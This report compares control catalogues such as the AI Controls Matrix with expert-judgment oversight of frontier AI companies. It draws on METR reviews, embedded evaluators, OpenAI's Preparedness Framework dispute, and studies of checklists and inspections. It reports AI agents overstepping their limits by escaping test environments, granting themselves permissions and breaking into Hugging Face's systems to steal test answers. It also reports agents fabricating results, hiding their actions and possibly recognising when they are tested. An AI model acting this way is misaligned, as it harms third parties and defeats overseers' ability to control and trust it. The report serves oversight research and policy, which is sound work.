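# Control catalogues and judgment-based oversight for catching dangerous AI behaviour

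## What control catalogues and judgment-based oversight are

Control catalogues and judgment-based oversight are two ways for outsiders to check whether a company that builds advanced AI keeps its systems from doing serious harm. A *control* is a safeguard that a company says it operates and that an auditor can test, such as a blocked network route or a sign-off staff must obtain before releasing a model. A *control catalogue* is a standard list of controls, often hundreds of them, that an auditor checks the company against item by item. In *judgment-based oversight*, experts decide for themselves what to examine inside the company, then give an overall view of the danger and their reasons for it.

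This report concerns *dangerous AI behaviour*, meaning conduct by an AI system that could cause serious harm, though both methods have other uses, such as protecting customers' data and preventing biased outputs. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, has documented 44 incidents involving *agents*, which are AI models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents knowingly went against what their users wanted. Some broke out of test environments or gave themselves permissions that nobody had granted. Others made up results or tried to hide what they had done. Much of this resembles cheating in an exam more than catastrophe, but the two can overlap. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into the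 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

### What an overseer can check

An *audit* is a structured examination in which someone independent of the work gathers evidence and compares it with a requirement. A *finding* is a result the auditor records, usually a mismatch, for example that nobody reviewed the access logs in March. Audits produce *assurance*. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from the auditors' professional body, in which assurance means evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls work.

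Requirements differ in how precise they are. A *rule* is specific enough that an inspector can check compliance as a matter of fact, for example that a machine used for testing new models has no route to the public internet. A *principle* states a broad duty that the company and its overseer must interpret in each case, for example that a company must contain its models during testing in proportion to what they can do. Inspectors are more likely to disagree about what is "in proportion" than about whether a route exists. However, an inspector who checks only for a direct route will pass a laboratory whose test machines can reach the internet through an intermediate server, while an inspector applying the principle has grounds to object.

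Many catalogue items are principles rather than rules, so the distinction between catalogues and expert judgment only loosely matches the distinction between rules and principles.

An overseer must also choose what to check. Checking procedures means finding out whether the company does what it says it does, such as whether the sign-off took place and whether someone reads the logs. Checking outcomes means finding out what happened, such as whether a model ever escaped and how long it stayed out. Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but for the worst harms they come too late, so overseers rely instead on near misses and *evaluations*, which are planned tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

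The overseer can also check the quality of the company's reasoning. Some AI companies now publish *risk reports*, which argue how much danger their models pose and why, and a reviewer can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR thought that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly, but that the reasoning was not strong enough in several places. It disagreed most with Anthropic's assessment of whether the model had harmful tendencies. METR thought *evaluation awareness* might have weakened the results, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had carried out the assessment and filed the results would have missed this problem.

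### One control, step by step

The AI Controls Matrix is an example of a control catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing. The current version, 1.1, dates from June 2026 and lists 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It has a companion questionnaire of 320 questions that a company can use to assess itself or an outsider can use to assess the company.

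Most of the domains would be familiar from a cloud-security audit, because the matrix contains the whole of the Alliance's older cloud catalogue. They include application security, physical security, human resources and business continuity. The one wholly new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls, though other domains also contain controls specific to AI. The threats that Bregkou lists under Model Security include tampering with a model, unauthorised access to it, and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These threats are mostly things that people do to a model, rather than harm that an agent causes on its own.

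To fill that gap, the Cloud Security Alliance is developing an extension, described on its *Catastrophic Risk Annex* project page, that will add controls for failures that could cause catastrophic harm. Work started in June 2026, pilot audits should follow in 2027, and the Alliance expects to finish in December 2027.

For an auditor who wants to know whether a model could do serious harm during testing, the most relevant item in the current matrix is AIS-13, "AI Sandboxing". A *sandbox* is a computing environment that isolates a program from everything outside it. AIS-13 requires companies to "execute AI tools and plugins in isolated environments", so that they cannot disrupt critical systems or be used to get from one machine to another. The control's wording covers tools and plugins. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) extends the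 check to models themselves and sets out four steps.

The auditor begins by interviewing the security architects, research scientists and engineers who run the sandboxes. She also collects the written policies and reads the technical documentation on topics such as network access and process isolation.

Next she establishes what there is to audit, which auditors call the population. She obtains an inventory of the company's models, code interpreters, plugin systems and training infrastructure. The guidelines require this inventory to include the environments in which the company evaluates its models. She compares it with other records, such as deployment files and public announcements, to check for omissions, then sorts the components by risk. The inventory needs to be complete because any test environment missing from it will also be left out of the later steps.

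In the third step she draws a risk-weighted sample and inspects the evidence. She looks at configurations, permissions, and limits on computing power and running time. She reviews the records of security tests, including attempts to break containment, and checks that the company monitors what its models do and has a plan for incidents. One entry covers techniques for giving a model acceptable aims, along with content filters and the security of the model's standing instructions. She mostly examines evidence that the company tested its sandbox, and the guidelines do not call for her to attack it herself.

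In the last step, evaluation and reporting, the auditor assesses how well the sandboxes contain what runs inside them, how well they withstand deliberate attack, and whether the isolation is proportionate to each model's capabilities. The guidelines set no threshold for these assessments, and their introduction calls for professional judgment. Two competent auditors could therefore complete every step and reach different conclusions, but the catalogue ensures that both will have examined sandboxing and asked for the evaluation environments.

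The matrix also requires an independent assessment at least once a year. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly assessments. How much that matters depends on what the auditor examined. By their estimate, assurance about a model's own behaviour becomes outdated fastest, because new models and new ways to get around their restrictions keep appearing. Access controls and logging change more slowly, and lines of authority more slowly still.

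A company can get public credit for this by entering the Alliance's registry. The lower level requires a self-assessment. The higher level requires an automated score of the company's answers and an outside certificate under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). By May 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and the software companies Sierra and Zendesk had submitted entries, and Microsoft and Zendesk had reached the higher level.

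The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, and it is already in use. As a *management system standard*, it sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work and gives only high-level objectives for the controls themselves. A certificate is therefore evidence about how a company manages risk, and much weaker evidence about any particular model. The standard still overlaps heavily with the matrix. Bregkou reports that it fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and lacks a counterpart for only five.

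The US government's effort is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a large general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It is preparing *overlays* for AI, which are selections of these controls fitted to a particular kind of system. NIST first aimed to have a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of five planned uses, predictive AI. The overlay for companies that develop AI had not yet appeared. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

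### The same question without a list

An expert reviewer with wide access would start from the harm and work backwards, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and whether such a group could survive attempts to shut it down. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and shared non-public information about how its staff used AI and how the company monitored it.

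METR grouped its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It judged that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust, and it expected this second reassurance to weaken within months as the models improved. Readers can accept this conclusion or dispute one of the reasons for it, but they can't tick it off like an item on a checklist.

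The same three headings apply to the question about testing. Means covers what this particular model can do, such as whether it could find an unknown flaw in the software that separates the sandbox from the internet. To judge that, a reviewer needs access to the model, preferably in more than one version. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. However, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published about the model.

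Motive is harder to assess. The reviewer reads records of earlier incidents for signs that the model will break a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. A clean record is not conclusive, because training may have suppressed the evidence of worse tendencies without removing the tendencies themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes this possibility among the things an assessor should examine.

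When the reviewer considers opportunity, she examines the sandbox and the people watching it, which AIS-13 also covers. The auditor asks whether the isolation exists and is adequate for models of this kind, while the reviewer asks what this particular model would try, given what she has learned about it, and whether anyone would notice.

The Decoder reports that METR thinks independent investigators of an incident should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. They would try to find out whether the agent deceived anyone, whether several copies worked together, and whether part of its training had rewarded the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It also depends on the company's consent. In METR's pilot, any of the four companies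 could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information.

### Preventing, detecting and acting

The question "Could this model do serious harm during testing?" combines three jobs that an overseer should keep separate. *Preventing* a failure means the dangerous act does not happen, because the network route is closed or the model does not attempt it. *Detecting* a failure means someone learns of the act, ideally while it is still under way. *Acting* on a failure means someone with the authority stops the test, cancels stolen passwords, warns the victim or holds back the release.

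A company can do well at one of these and badly at another. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about its agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. OpenAI therefore could not call it off.

AIS-13 touches all three jobs, with its checks on isolation, monitoring and incident plans, but an auditor's evidence is not equally good for each. She can confirm in an afternoon that a route is closed. She can also confirm that a monitoring system exists, but testing how well it catches an agent that is trying to avoid it mainly requires people to try to avoid it themselves. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing that to OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR's *Updates* page for October 2026 records that they discovered a number of new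 vulnerabilities. Exercises like this suit expert reviewers, who can follow a weakness wherever it leads, but they last only a few weeks, while a closed route keeps working after the reviewers leave.

By default, an outside overseer of either kind can help least with acting on dangerous behaviour. An incident plan on file shows that staff know whom to call, but it is little evidence of whether the person who answers will stop a test that a product launch depends on. An auditor can withhold a certificate and METR can publish a critical review, but under voluntary arrangements like these neither can order the company to stop.

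## The case for long lists of auditable controls

Outside overseers usually cannot order an AI company to stop, so much of their influence depends on showing that it broke a commitment. Supporters of control catalogues think lists help most with this. If a catalogue requires a network route to be closed and an auditor finds it open, she can report a violation without having to prove that anyone acted in bad faith or persuade executives that the open route made a catastrophe more likely.

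Lists also make companies easier to compare. If an auditor asks four companies for the same evidence, differences in the results mostly reflect differences between the companies, whereas separate assessments by four experts may also differ because each expert chose to look at different things. Matt Honea, head of security at Hippocratic AI, makes a related point in SecurityWeek's *Timeless Compliance* about SOC 2, a common format for audit reports on security controls. He thinks SOC 2 succeeded because everyone agreed on what the report should look like, so a company could give the same one to a thousand customers.

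Honea dislikes long lists, though. AI vendors now receive questionnaires of 300 questions, many of which ask about their "approach" to something, and a vendor with a good technical writer can answer these as well as one with a good safety programme. Honea would keep a question only if a company can answer it with evidence, such as a log or a configuration file, and a bad answer would change a decision. Supporters of long catalogues can easily accept the first test, because the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already direct auditors to configurations and test records, but the second is much harder to meet with 247 control objectives.

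Another argument is that lists preserve lessons from past failures. Staff who lived through an incident eventually leave, and staff at other companies never experienced it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new requirements OpenAI set itself after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Breaking one component of a research environment should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Monitoring systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. Each of these requirements could go into a catalogue almost unchanged, and companies that have never had such an incident would then have to meet it too. Routine checks might also catch simpler mistakes, such as the misconfigured test environments that came to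 light in 2026.

Finally, auditing against a list requires fewer rare experts. Few people can test a company's monitoring by trying to evade it, as staff from METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, but many more can learn to confirm that a route is closed or that a sign-off took place. With a catalogue, a small group of specialists can decide once what to check, and ordinary auditors can then check it at every company.

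### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor and economist Kaplow (1992) put this last argument in economic terms. He compares rules with what lawyers call standards, meaning principles rather than technical standards like ISO/IEC 42001. He says they differ in when someone works out what the law requires. A lawmaker sets a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, while a judge decides afterwards what a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, required. Until then, drivers have to predict what the judge will think.

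Rules therefore cost more to write and less to apply. In its simplest form, the argument is that a rule pays for itself when

n × s > W

where W is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the saving each time someone applies it, and n is the number of times that happens. Suppose experts need 2,000 extra hours to turn "contain your models adequately" into a set of precise requirements, and each later application takes 10 hours less as a result. The rule breaks even after 200 applications. Applications include a company's own attempts to work out what it must do, as well as audits.

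On this view, rules work well for sandboxing because much the same questions about network routes and permissions come up in every test environment and with every new model. They work less well for determining whether a particular model has learned to hide its intentions, because the question may take a different form with the next model and the experts would have to start again.

Kaplow also argues that rules change behaviour more reliably than standards do. A company that can cheaply find out what a rule requires is more likely to do it. Under a standard, the company would have to pay for advice about what a future reviewer will want, so it may go without advice or guess wrong. Rules can therefore prevent some failures before an inspector arrives.

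A common complaint about rules is that they forbid harmless things and miss harmful ones. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of whether requirements are set before or after people act, since a rule set in advance can be as detailed as its writers like. For example, a rule against direct routes to the internet can be extended to cover indirect ones. The new version takes longer to write and audit, but it fits the danger better. Catalogues grow to hundreds of items partly through such revisions, so length alone is not a sign of bad design.

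The weak point of this argument is the small number of companies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, cites a count of only 12 frontier AI companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. With so few companies, a rule is worth the effort only if each company can use it repeatedly, which isn't possible if the technology changes after two or three models.

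In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) agree that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but warn that rules can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules over time. They also list the assumptions behind this advice and accept that someone who rejects them might want more rules now. A supporter of catalogues would probably reject the assumption that regulators are better at assessing companies' practices than at writing detailed rules, because assessing a frontier company's practices takes scarce experts too, and the paper also assumes that regulators have limited expertise.

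My reading of the balance would be premature here without evidence on how well experts judge in the first place.

### Experts against formulas

The case for lists also draws on research into how well experts combine evidence. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions an expert makes by reading a person's file with predictions a clerk makes by putting the same facts into a fixed formula. He reviewed about 20 studies that tried both, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or how well a student would do. In nearly all of them, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better.

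*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and human behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts clearly won in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Experienced experts had no particular advantage, and experts did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews.

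One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same result for the same facts, whereas people weigh them differently from one day to the next, and inspectors often disagree with each other. This suggests that an overseer of AI companies should have inspectors score each piece of evidence separately and then combine the scores by a fixed method, instead of asking them for an overall impression.

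However, existing catalogues mostly don't do this. The Cloud Security Alliance's sandboxing check relies on the auditor's judgment for the final step, where Meehl would have wanted a formula. Counting how many of 247 items a company has met would be a formula of a sort, but nobody has shown that the count predicts dangerous AI behaviour.

It would be hard to show that a list of controls catches dangerous AI behaviour better than expert judgment does. Researchers could test parole formulas against thousands of released prisoners, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The psychologist Robyn Dawes offered a partial solution in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which found that formulas often beat experts even when they weighted every factor equally. An overseer might therefore manage without precise weights, but she would still need to know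 which factors matter.

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the expert should ignore its prediction. A model with a dangerous ability that no earlier model had could be a similar case. The research gives good reason to distrust an expert's overall impression of familiar evidence, but much less reason to do without experts who look for unfamiliar evidence.

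### The surgical checklist

Advocates of checklists often cite surgery, as Honea does. Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a 19-item World Health Organization list in eight hospitals, in cities including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Manila. Surgical teams stopped before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient left the operating room. At each stop they confirmed basic facts aloud, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the count of sponges and instruments.

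The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. These are very large effects for a checklist that fits on one card, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals without it. Other changes during the same period could therefore explain some of the improvement, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching.

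A much larger study followed in Ontario. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results were consistent with a modest reduction in deaths, but not with anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues had found.

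The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), that many Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. Hospitals had to report publicly how often they completed it, and they reported near-perfect rates, but ticking a box takes less effort than stopping to talk. The eight hospitals in the first study had more help introducing it, and three months may be too short for a surgical team to change its habits. Others point out that Ontario's death rate was already low, which left less room for improvement. Or the first study may have overstated the benefit. We can't tell from the two studies which explanation matters most, because Urbach and colleagues did not observe the operations.

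The surgical checklist has 19 items, while a control catalogue has hundreds. Surgeons and nurses use the checklist themselves while they can still prevent a mistake, whereas an auditor usually uses a catalogue months later to examine other people's work. Ontario's public reporting of completion rates may be a better comparison for a catalogue, and it is a less encouraging precedent. The surgical evidence supports short prompts that people act on at the time, such as a few questions that engineers must answer before they start a dangerous test, but it lends little support to a long annual audit.

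### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A February 2026 dispute over an OpenAI model is better evidence for precise written requirements, because it depended on the wording of a single commitment.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law firm Davis Polk explains that developers must also follow the practices they describe in it. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

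OpenAI had published commitments well before the law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels and lists the safeguards each level requires. If OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally, the list includes safeguards against *misalignment*, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend.

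On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model OpenAI launched that it was treating as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also acknowledged there that its internal monitoring examined the model's activity only after the fact, and so was not adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require.

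The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitment and therefore the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

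The text gives OpenAI some support. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the cybersecurity entry, and a separate table calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But the phrase is in the description of the risk, and the neighbouring list of required safeguards contains no such condition. An April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gave the same reading of the cybersecurity entry as the Midas Project later did, but qualified it with "probably". The critics' reading seems more natural to me.

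OpenAI's claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy is also open to question. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it was not as cautious about long-range autonomy, for which it admitted it had no robust test. The same system card reports that US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. This does not prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes the model's lack of autonomy less certain.

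No authority has publicly settled the matter. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a model is released. Even so, the precise wording let a small group with no inside access make a specific allegation within days, and OpenAI had to answer it. If OpenAI had promised only to take "appropriate" precautions, the Midas Project would have needed evidence about the model itself.

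Other companies' commitments show the same effect. Gallagher reports that xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test, then a week later released one that lied 71.9% of the time. Outsiders could check the promise by comparing two numbers, although xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Google had promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When its updated Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, Google first answered that its existing evaluations still applied. Critics could call the increase material, but they had no agreed threshold to cite.

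The argument over OpenAI's wording resumed in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several critics who thought the models involved had reached that level. But one definition of Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level, and that it had paused some training and would revise the framework.

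Precise commitments also give companies a reason to write vaguer ones. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which is now its official framework under the California law. Its top two cybersecurity tiers closely follow the old definitions of High and Critical, but they carry no specific safeguards or requirement to halt development. OpenAI instead commits to implementing "appropriate safety mitigations" and keeping the remaining risk within acceptable levels. The Preparedness Framework still exists, and OpenAI describes it as the foundation of its approach. But a critic who alleges a breach of the newer document must dispute OpenAI's judgment about what is acceptable, which is much harder to do from outside the company.

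Supporters of catalogues would have someone other than the company write the requirements. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that auditors apply and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy writer Dean Ball, however, has argued that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that California's law benefits from leaving the details open. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details and suggests that licensed private bodies could write them under government supervision. The Cloud Security Alliance already writes detailed requirements for AI companies, but adoption is voluntary.

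## The case for oversight by expert judgment

Even a detailed catalogue required by law can only include controls for failures that someone has already imagined. Supporters of judgment-based oversight doubt that anyone can reliably foresee the worst ones. Each new model can do things that earlier models could not, and a company may not learn that a model can defeat a safeguard until it does. An expert who spends time with the new model has a chance of noticing beforehand.

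Supporters also argue that danger often comes from a combination of parts that are acceptable on their own. Suppose a company lets its test machines download software through one approved server, tests a model skilled at finding software flaws, and has staff read the monitoring alerts each morning. An auditor could reasonably pass the server and the alert procedure, and testing a capable model is fine. But together they could allow the model to escape through a flaw in the server overnight, before anyone reads the alerts. A catalogue can include controls for particular combinations, but 247 controls make more than 30,000 pairs, so somebody has to judge which ones are worth examining.

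An expert can also follow a lead. If she notices in one transcript that an agent deleted part of a log, she can drop her plans and spend the week finding out whether it did so elsewhere. An auditor with 200 items still to check has good reason to record the deletion and move on. Outsiders may also turn up leads by asking for evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that its staff, while gathering transcripts for METR, came across a set that their own search had missed. This led them to a fourth case of a Claude model getting into another organisation's systems without permission.

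All of this describes what a good expert could do. A large trial in India came close to testing whether real inspectors choose their targets well.

### Factory inspections in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, on a study of 960 industrial plants. Many plants received fewer inspections than the regulator's prescribed minimum. The researchers chose a group of plants at random and had the regulator raise inspections there to the minimum, which roughly doubled the rate. Because the choice was random, inspectors could not direct the extra visits to the plants they suspected most. Among the remaining plants, inspectors continued to use their own judgment about which to visit.

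In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect plants in the first group, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But the extra inspections did not make the regulator more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants whose emissions were five times the legal standard, and plants improved their compliance only slightly.

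The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose for themselves, the plants they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues used records of about 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator to model how inspectors pick targets and how plants respond. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also estimated that an average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits seldom reached the extreme polluters that faced the heaviest costs.

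This is good evidence against judging an inspection programme by its number of visits and citations, because the regulator doubled both without finding more of the worst cases. It's also good evidence for letting inspectors choose where to look, although the threefold figure comes from a simulation.

The Gujarat result is much weaker evidence on whether experts should reach an overall verdict. Inspectors used their discretion to choose plants, but then compared emissions with a fixed standard, so someone who accepts Meehl's case for formulas could accept this result too. Random assignment is also easy to improve on. The Cloud Security Alliance tells its auditors to draw a risk-weighted sample, and a good formula for choosing plants might have done better than the inspectors did. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and that better monitoring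 would reduce emissions.

The comparison with AI is weakest on how the inspectors gained their knowledge. A dirty plant usually stays dirty for a while, so past visits help an inspector decide where to go next. An AI evaluator may have to judge a model that is only weeks old. She might still know which teams take shortcuts and which kinds of training have caused trouble before, but she can hardly learn this from a questionnaire.

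### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies have therefore begun to host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

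Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the evidence could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this evidence on the public's behalf and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as possible. Anthropic thinks evaluators need to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks.

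Under the October terms, Anthropic can require some redactions to METR's reports but can no longer veto them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports earlier in the year, Anthropic could block publication. For one assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing information. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for that assessment.

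OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four assessors, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they run. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The agreed scope could be the most important of these terms, because an assessor who finds a lead outside it may have to ask OpenAI for permission to follow it.

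Apollo Research wants outside assessors to start earlier, while a model is still in training. Its main concern is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research (2026) warns that evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, could let a deceptive model pass. Apollo considers it too late to start with the finished model, which may already have learned both to deceive and to recognise tests. With access to the training run, assessors could compare earlier versions of the model and see what kinds of behaviour the training rewarded.

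Companies might reply that they understand their own training far better than any outsider does. Apollo Research accepts this, but argues that recognising scheming takes different skills from building models. A specialist group could develop those skills once and use them at several companies, provided that outside assessment of training becomes normal instead of remaining a one-off arrangement with one willing developer. Apollo would presumably carry out some of these assessments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still seems sound for any danger that a model can learn to hide. It matters less for a danger like an open network route, which looks the same before and after training.

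### Anthropic's February risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how experts use access. One section of the February 2026 report covered *automated R&D*, the possibility that AI systems take over research and produce dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI, too quickly for people to manage. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe.

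Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in general because it is the field Anthropic understands best. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not do everything an entry-level researcher at the company does, and so was not close to automating research in any important field. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

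METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what the reviewers found when they obtained the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up. The lowest answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, so a respondent who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

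Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers already implied low risk. Four of the five ended up in the lowest category. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Anthropic asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", and opened the survey by telling staff that it would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

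METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately even if nobody influenced them, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. It disputed the argument's logic too. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while humans only chose the research direction, progress could become much faster even though the model had not fully automated anyone's field.

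Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own testing of Opus 4.6, and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The second reason is sensible for Opus 4.6 but cannot help decide whether to release the next model. METR published its review in May, too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6.

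METR recommended that future surveys have more respondents, more neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of progress, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. A catalogue could include most of these recommendations, and an ordinary auditor could check them next time. But before METR read the survey critically, an auditor would probably have checked whether Anthropic had consulted its staff and found that it had.

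### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. It kept its estimate of the risk from automated R&D at "low" and raised its estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed both sections but had very different access for each.

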